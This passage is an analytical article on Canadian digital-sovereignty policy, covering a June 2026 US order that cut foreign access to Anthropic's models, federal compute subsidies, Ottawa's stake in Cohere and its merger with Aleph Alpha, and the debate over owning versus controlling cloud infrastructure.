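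Geist would rather change the law so that companies face serious Canadian penalties for giving up Canadian data. A provider could then show an American judge that obeying a warrant would mean penalties in Canada, and the judge might narrow the order. Appleton supports such a law but points to the Bank of Nova Scotia cases of the 1980s, in which American courts used heavy fines to enforce demands for records even though complying would have broken foreign law. With a blocking law, companies might therefore get some orders narrowed but still face penalties in one country or the other when they don't.

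### The June 2026 shutdown

While Canadians were arguing about who could read their data, the US government showed that it could take away a tool they were using. Anthropic feared that hackers would misuse its Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. It therefore gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix their own weaknesses first. On 2 June 2026 Solomon confirmed that Canada had joined. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards for general use.

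On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To make sure it complied, the company switched both models off for everyone. The department's letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Rieger's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (2026). Anthropic suspected that officials had learned of a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

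*Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney says US AI restrictions underscore risks* (Gillies, 2026) reports that Carney, who was in Ireland that weekend, said nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada and others would be at fault if they "don't build out and diversify". Aidan Gomez of Cohere, which sells an alternative to American AI models, called the order a "massive wake-up call".

On Monday 15 June, while Mythos 5 was switched off for all customers, Solomon told MPs, "We have access, and we are part of project glasswing". He didn't mention the order in that answer or say which version of Mythos he meant. It was probably Claude Mythos Preview, the version named in BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* when Canada joined the project. The order named Mythos 5, so his statement could have been accurate if the preview was still running, but the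 news reports don't make clear whether it was. Either way, MPs could easily have concluded that the shutdown hadn't affected Canada.

The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day. At first, only a group of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. Riehl (2026) reported in *Canadians can once again access Anthropic’s Fable after US lifts ban* that it was still unclear on 2 July whether Canada had access to Mythos 5. The technique that prompted the restrictions had reportedly come from Amazon researchers, and Anthropic said it also worked on other models.

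Solomon gave his "clarification moment" interview to BetaKit before the restrictions ended. Asked whether Canada had a plan to regain access to Mythos or needed its own alternatives, he said Canada had to "do two things at once". He stressed the government's close contact with Washington, then the need for choice.

The episode's importance is easy to overstate. The order applied to all foreigners, not just Canadians, and there is no sign that the US government was using it to win a trade dispute. Fable 5 had been public for only a few days, so few Canadian services can have depended on it. Ordering Amazon to stop hosting an ally's hospital records would be a much bigger step.

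But it exposed the risk of losing access, which the CLOUD Act debate mostly misses. No Canadian data changed hands in June. The protections that Solomon had cited in October did not apply to a loss of access, and encryption keys would not have prevented it. American investigators need a judge's warrant for specific data, whereas the Commerce Department cut off a whole class of users with a letter.

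Anthropic's customers lost the two models within hours, while the industry department expected to need two or three years to leave Amazon. A department could replace a general-purpose chatbot fairly quickly if it had tested another one in advance. Replacing Mythos would be harder, because Canada had joined Glasswing to get a capability it couldn't easily find elsewhere.

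## Canadian-owned data centres and AI companies

Canada can leave an American supplier only if it has an alternative. Solomon wants to fund Canadian ones, and by the end of 2026 the main federal commitments totalled up to C$4.8 billion. But C$2 billion of that predates his time in office, and some of the money reaches American companies.

### Older money and new

Justin Trudeau's government announced the C$2 billion Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy in 2024. The first three rows below list its three parts, and the other rows list money that the Carney government added.

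| Commitment | Up to | Announced | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | C$700 million | 2024 | Help for companies that build AI data centres in Canada |
| Public supercomputing | C$1 billion | 2024 | Shared machines, including a new supercomputer |
| Compute Access Fund | C$300 million | 2024 | Part of smaller companies' computing bills |
| Compute Access Fund, second round | C$700 million | June 2026 | The same |
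| Technology Growth Fund | C$500 million | June 2026 | Loans to technology companies, or shares in them |
| Stake in Cohere | C$1.6 billion | October 2026 | Shares in one company |

More than half of the new money is for a single company, Cohere. The total for AI for All is less clear. In the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 045* (2026), the Conservative MP Raquel Dancho put it at C$2.3 billion. Minutes later, Solomon listed programmes worth C$3.2 billion, including C$1.5 billion from the Business Development Bank of Canada. If Dancho's figure is right, some of the money Solomon listed came from outside the strategy.

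The supercomputer award was due in autumn 2026. The supercomputer should help researchers more than hospitals, which need a service that handles their records every day.

The push for Canadian infrastructure also includes Telus data centres in British Columbia. Because Telus operates in the United States as well, these centres offer better protection against a US shutdown of services than against a US warrant for data.

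Some Canadian data centres do not need public money. In February 2026, Solomon told MPs about a C$1.2 billion data centre that QScale, a Canadian company, had built near Quebec City entirely with private investment. Such investment helps his goal, but it complicates the case for subsidies because Ottawa could end up paying for buildings that investors would have financed anyway.

### What the Compute Access Fund does to a C$100,000 bill

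The Compute Access Fund covers 67% of a company's computing costs if it uses a Canadian provider and 50% if it uses a foreign one. On a C$100,000 bill, the company would pay C$33,000 with a Canadian provider and C$50,000 with a foreign one.

That is a strong incentive, because the Canadian provider could charge about C$151,500 for the same work, 52% more than the foreign provider, before the foreign provider became cheaper for the customer. At that price, though, Ottawa would pay about C$101,500, more than the foreign provider's whole bill.

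The fund also halves the price of American computing. A small company that would otherwise have bought none might use the money to start on Amazon's cloud, build its product around Amazon's tools and find it expensive to leave when the subsidy ends. Favouring Canadian providers somewhat limits wider adoption, because their higher subsidy rate uses up the money sooner. At these rates, C$700 million would support C$1.4 billion of computing from foreign providers but only about C$1.04 billion from Canadian ones.

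Solomon told BetaKit that "the last government" had designed the fund. His department had expected a few hundred applications but got "a firehose", which took a long time to check. He promised to adjust the fund to favour Canadian companies more clearly. The share of recipients who chose a Canadian provider would be much better evidence of demand for Canadian computing than the number of applications, which shows only that companies want cheaper computing.

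### Cohere, the national champion

Cohere sells to businesses and governments, many in heavily regulated industries. Solomon's ministry signed a memorandum of understanding with the company, and he described the agreement to MPs as a way to get government using Canadian technology. heise online's *AI Collaboration* reports that he said "We take care of our champions" in Berlin in April 2026 and gave government contracts as an example. AI for All turned this into policy by making the government a "strategic anchor customer" for Canadian AI firms, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026).

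Canada and Germany announced a digital alliance in December 2025, followed by a Sovereign Technology Alliance (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). On 24 April 2026 Cohere agreed to buy Aleph Alpha, once Germany's hope for a rival to OpenAI. Solomon and Wildberger, the German digital minister, appeared with the companies to announce the deal. Schwarz Group, Lidl's owner and a major Aleph Alpha shareholder, promised to invest US$600 million in Cohere.

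Solomon told BetaKit that the alliance "led to" the merger. heise online gives more credit to Schwarz's digital arm, without which the deal would probably not have happened. Both could be true, since government support may have helped the merger win approval in Berlin, while Schwarz brought the money and a cloud business. The Logic reported that Cohere plans to sell a sovereign AI service on that cloud, StackIt. This would give Cohere's customers a host that no American company owns, although it would be a German one.

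On his November visit to Berlin, Solomon spoke at a session on cooperation among "tech middle powers" and joined a discussion that Chancellor Friedrich Merz hosted. He also met the software company SAP, the security firm Giesecke+Devrient and Schwarz Digits to discuss AI adoption in Canada, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. So the partnership gives Cohere access to the German market and German suppliers a chance to be considered in Canada.

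### Who owns the merged company

Cohere's existing shareholders were to receive about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%, according to a Handelsblatt report that Mukherjee and Ersen (2026) cite. Some of that 90% would belong to foreign investors. Trinh (2026), in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*, counts more than 60 investors in Cohere, and the major ones include the American chipmaker Nvidia as well as Schwarz and Bell.

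On 29 October 2026 Carney announced that Ottawa would buy up to C$1.6 billion of Cohere's shares. The company was aiming to raise as much as C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion, according to *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026). At that valuation, roughly three times what Cohere had been worth a year earlier, the full federal investment would buy about 4.5% of the company. In July, when discussing a fund less than a third the size of this investment, Solomon had told BetaKit that governments had to be careful about risking taxpayers' money on shares.

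Ottawa can't control Cohere by voting a 4.5% stake, so its influence depends on the conditions of its investment. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), Cohere must stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs there by 2030, and commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in the country. Ottawa will pay in stages, and Cohere will report on its progress.

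Cohere and Aleph Alpha agreed in September that their merged firm would keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*).

Germany is getting similar promises from Cohere in return for a symbolic one-euro stake. Its digital ministry confirmed in late November that the federal government would take the stake, which comes with extensive special rights (Knauth, 2026, *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*). A ministry spokesman said Cohere was committing to protect jobs, research and investment in Germany. Berlin is considering a larger stake.

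The comparison shows that a government doesn't need many shares to get guarantees, though it isn't entirely fair to Ottawa, which should get its money back if Cohere does well. Germany also had other things to offer, including a large market. Cohere has now promised jobs and research to two governments, which may want different things if the company ever has to cut back.

### Are there only four countries with large language models?

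Solomon often justifies support for Cohere by saying that few countries have a company like it. He told MPs in February 2026 that only the United States, China, France and Canada had companies making large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. He repeated the claim to BetaKit in the summer.

Taken literally, Solomon's claim is wrong. Naver and LG in South Korea, AI21 Labs in Israel and a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi had all released large language models before he spoke. Fortune (2026) names South Korea, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Japan among the countries trying to build alternatives to American and Chinese AI. Even Germany, Canada's partner, is a counterexample. Aleph Alpha had made language models before it turned to specialised business applications, and in October 2026 it released a new one, Kolibri, for public administration and industry, according to dpa-AFX's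 *Aleph Alpha* (2026).

Solomon may have meant companies that compete internationally with the best models. That list would be much shorter, and Canada's place on it less secure. Cohere concentrates on business tools, and the prime minister's office said the new investment would let the company develop "far more advanced models", which suggests its models were still behind the best.

Solomon uses the count to argue that Cohere is a rare strategic asset. If a dozen countries make usable models, Canada could protect itself against another American cut-off partly by keeping contracts with suppliers in several of them, which would cost far less than C$1.6 billion. Canada would then not need to own a model company to have an alternative to American models, though owning one would still bring jobs and expertise, and foreign governments could not so easily withhold its products.

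### Cooper, CoreWeave and the C$240 million

On 5 February 2026 the Conservative MP Michael Cooper asked Solomon about C$240 million that Ottawa had given Cohere under the 2024 compute strategy. Cooper said Cohere had given the same amount to CoreWeave, an American company based in New Jersey, to build and operate a data centre, and asked whether the government had known beforehand that this would happen. The full exchange is in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #26 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*.

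Solomon never answered yes or no. He first said he was proud of the investment and made his four-countries claim. Pressed again, he said the money had gone to a Canadian company with Canadian jobs and intellectual property. Cooper then cited a December 2024 newspaper report in which a federal official said CoreWeave had been part of the process. Solomon replied, "We're not trying to tell companies how to innovate and do business".

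Cooper asked why Ottawa hadn't required a Canadian builder, such as eStruxture, which he said had operated 14 data centres. Solomon mentioned the government's agreement with Cohere and praised eStruxture and another Canadian firm, Denvr, before Cooper cut him off. In his last answer, Solomon said Cohere had "built a data centre here in Canada" and that supporting it was a matter of sovereignty. He wanted Canadians to use Canadian AI models, "not American ones, not Chinese ones".

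The deal predates Solomon's time in office, but he chose to defend it. Ottawa said in 2024 that the money would help Cohere pay for computing power at a new data centre in Canada, so some of it was always going to go to whoever ran the data centre. Cooper called this an unconditional handout to an American company. It would be more accurate to say that Ottawa helped a Canadian customer pay an American supplier, but Canadian taxpayers did help fund an American company's expansion, and Solomon did not deny it.

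Whether this was a failure of sovereignty depends on the layer:

- **Chips.** CoreWeave's data centres run on Nvidia chips, and a Canadian operator would probably have bought them too. If Washington banned exports to Canada, the installed chips would keep working, but Canada would struggle to replace or add to them.
- **Data centre.** CoreWeave is American, so the data centre's location in Canada wouldn't prevent a US shutdown or warrant. A Canadian operator would have made a real difference here.
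- **Model.** Cohere owns its models and could take them to another data centre if CoreWeave cut it off. That is better protection than Canadian users of Anthropic's models had in June 2026, but it works only if another data centre has enough free chips.

So Solomon was right about the model, and Cooper was right about the data centre. The deal would also fail the standard Solomon gave senators two months later, that very sensitive data needed a fully Canadian cloud. It is less clear that a Canadian firm could have done the job as quickly, because running data-centre buildings is different from running thousands of AI chips as one system. An open competition would have been the obvious way to find out who could do it.

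The October investment comes with the kind of conditions that Cooper found missing, with staged payments and public targets. But the published conditions require Cohere's C$1.7 billion of computing infrastructure only to be in Canada, not to be Canadian-owned. Cohere could apparently meet that target by using CoreWeave again.

### Control or ownership

ITIF, a Washington think tank that has received funding from large American technology companies, thinks Ottawa is wrong to pay for Canadian ownership, because Canadians are protected by control they can enforce, whoever owns the data centre. It lists four kinds of control: who can read the data, who can log in and change the system, how the provider must respond to legal demands, and whether the customer can move to another provider. A hospital could get all four in a contract with Microsoft and none from a Canadian company.

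ITIF cites cloud services in France and Germany that Microsoft has backed and that use its technology under local operating and legal arrangements, as well as a similar arrangement between the British defence ministry and Google. ITIF also argues that foreign warrants are a small part of the danger. Over four years, hackers linked to China broke into at least 20 Canadian government networks, and Canadian ownership of the servers would not have prevented the use of stolen passwords.

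ITIF's economic objection is about scale. Large providers spread the cost of security and spare capacity over customers around the world, and ITIF says they spend tens of billions of dollars on security. A Canadian copy would have fewer customers, so it would probably cost more and do less. ITIF thinks Canada's more urgent problems are slow adoption of technology and too few companies that grow large, and it warns that spending on duplicate data centres would worsen both. Shutting American firms out of contracts could also lead Washington to shut Canadian firms out of its own.

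ITIF's funding is a reason to check its claims carefully, since American cloud companies would lose business to a Canadian competitor. ITIF notes that Canadian providers also have a commercial interest and use sovereignty as a sales pitch.

ITIF's argument is largely right about secrecy and hacking but weaker on shutdowns. It imagines a research hospital that could lose its clinical trial records if an American provider withdrew, and replies that a less reliable Canadian cloud might fail as well. But the two are unlikely to fail at the same time for the same reason, so even a less reliable backup is useful. ITIF itself recommends backups and easy switching between providers. However, a backup would guard against an order from Washington only if its host were outside American control. That host could be Canadian or European.

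ITIF also compares the cloud to GPS, the American satellite navigation system, which Canada uses without having built its own. The comparison supports ITIF's view that Canada need not duplicate everything alone. But America's European allies spent a great deal on their own system, Galileo, even though GPS already worked well, partly to avoid depending on a system that the American military runs.

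Sean Mullin of the University of Toronto's Munk School takes a position between ITIF's and Solomon's. He told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (*Evidence Number 040*, 2026) that the goal should be freedom from coercion and that no middle power could build every layer of advanced AI alone. He would use the most sovereign systems for national security and let the market decide for ordinary businesses. He considers cloud infrastructure the most serious weakness that Canada can address. Ottawa's largest new commitment is instead to an AI model company, although some of that money may pay for data centres.

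Solomon responds to the cost objection by arguing that building at home brings Canada jobs and choice as well as security. His case is stronger because a domestic option also gives Canada bargaining power.

The jobs argument is the weakest of these. AI for All's headline target of 250,000 new jobs by 2031 depends on businesses adopting AI, which they can do with American products. Cohere has promised 1,000 jobs, or one for every C$1.6 million of federal investment. That isn't the cost per job, since Ottawa gets shares that it may be able to sell at a profit, but job creation is still a poor main reason for the investment, and choice and bargaining power are better ones.

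Several of these disagreements could be tested. Bids for the federal sovereign cloud could show how much more Canadian providers charge for the same service. The Compute Access Fund's records could show whether a 52% price cushion is enough to win customers. If most recipients still choose American clouds, price isn't the main obstacle, and a bigger subsidy would be a poor remedy. A department could move one important system to a Canadian host for a week and record what stops working. Ottawa could test the claim about bargaining power by comparing the terms Amazon and Microsoft offer before and after a credible Canadian bidder appears.

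This kind of test cannot establish how likely Washington is to cut Canada off, and the June order is only one case. People who agree on every price and outage record could still disagree about how much to spend on protection against being cut off.
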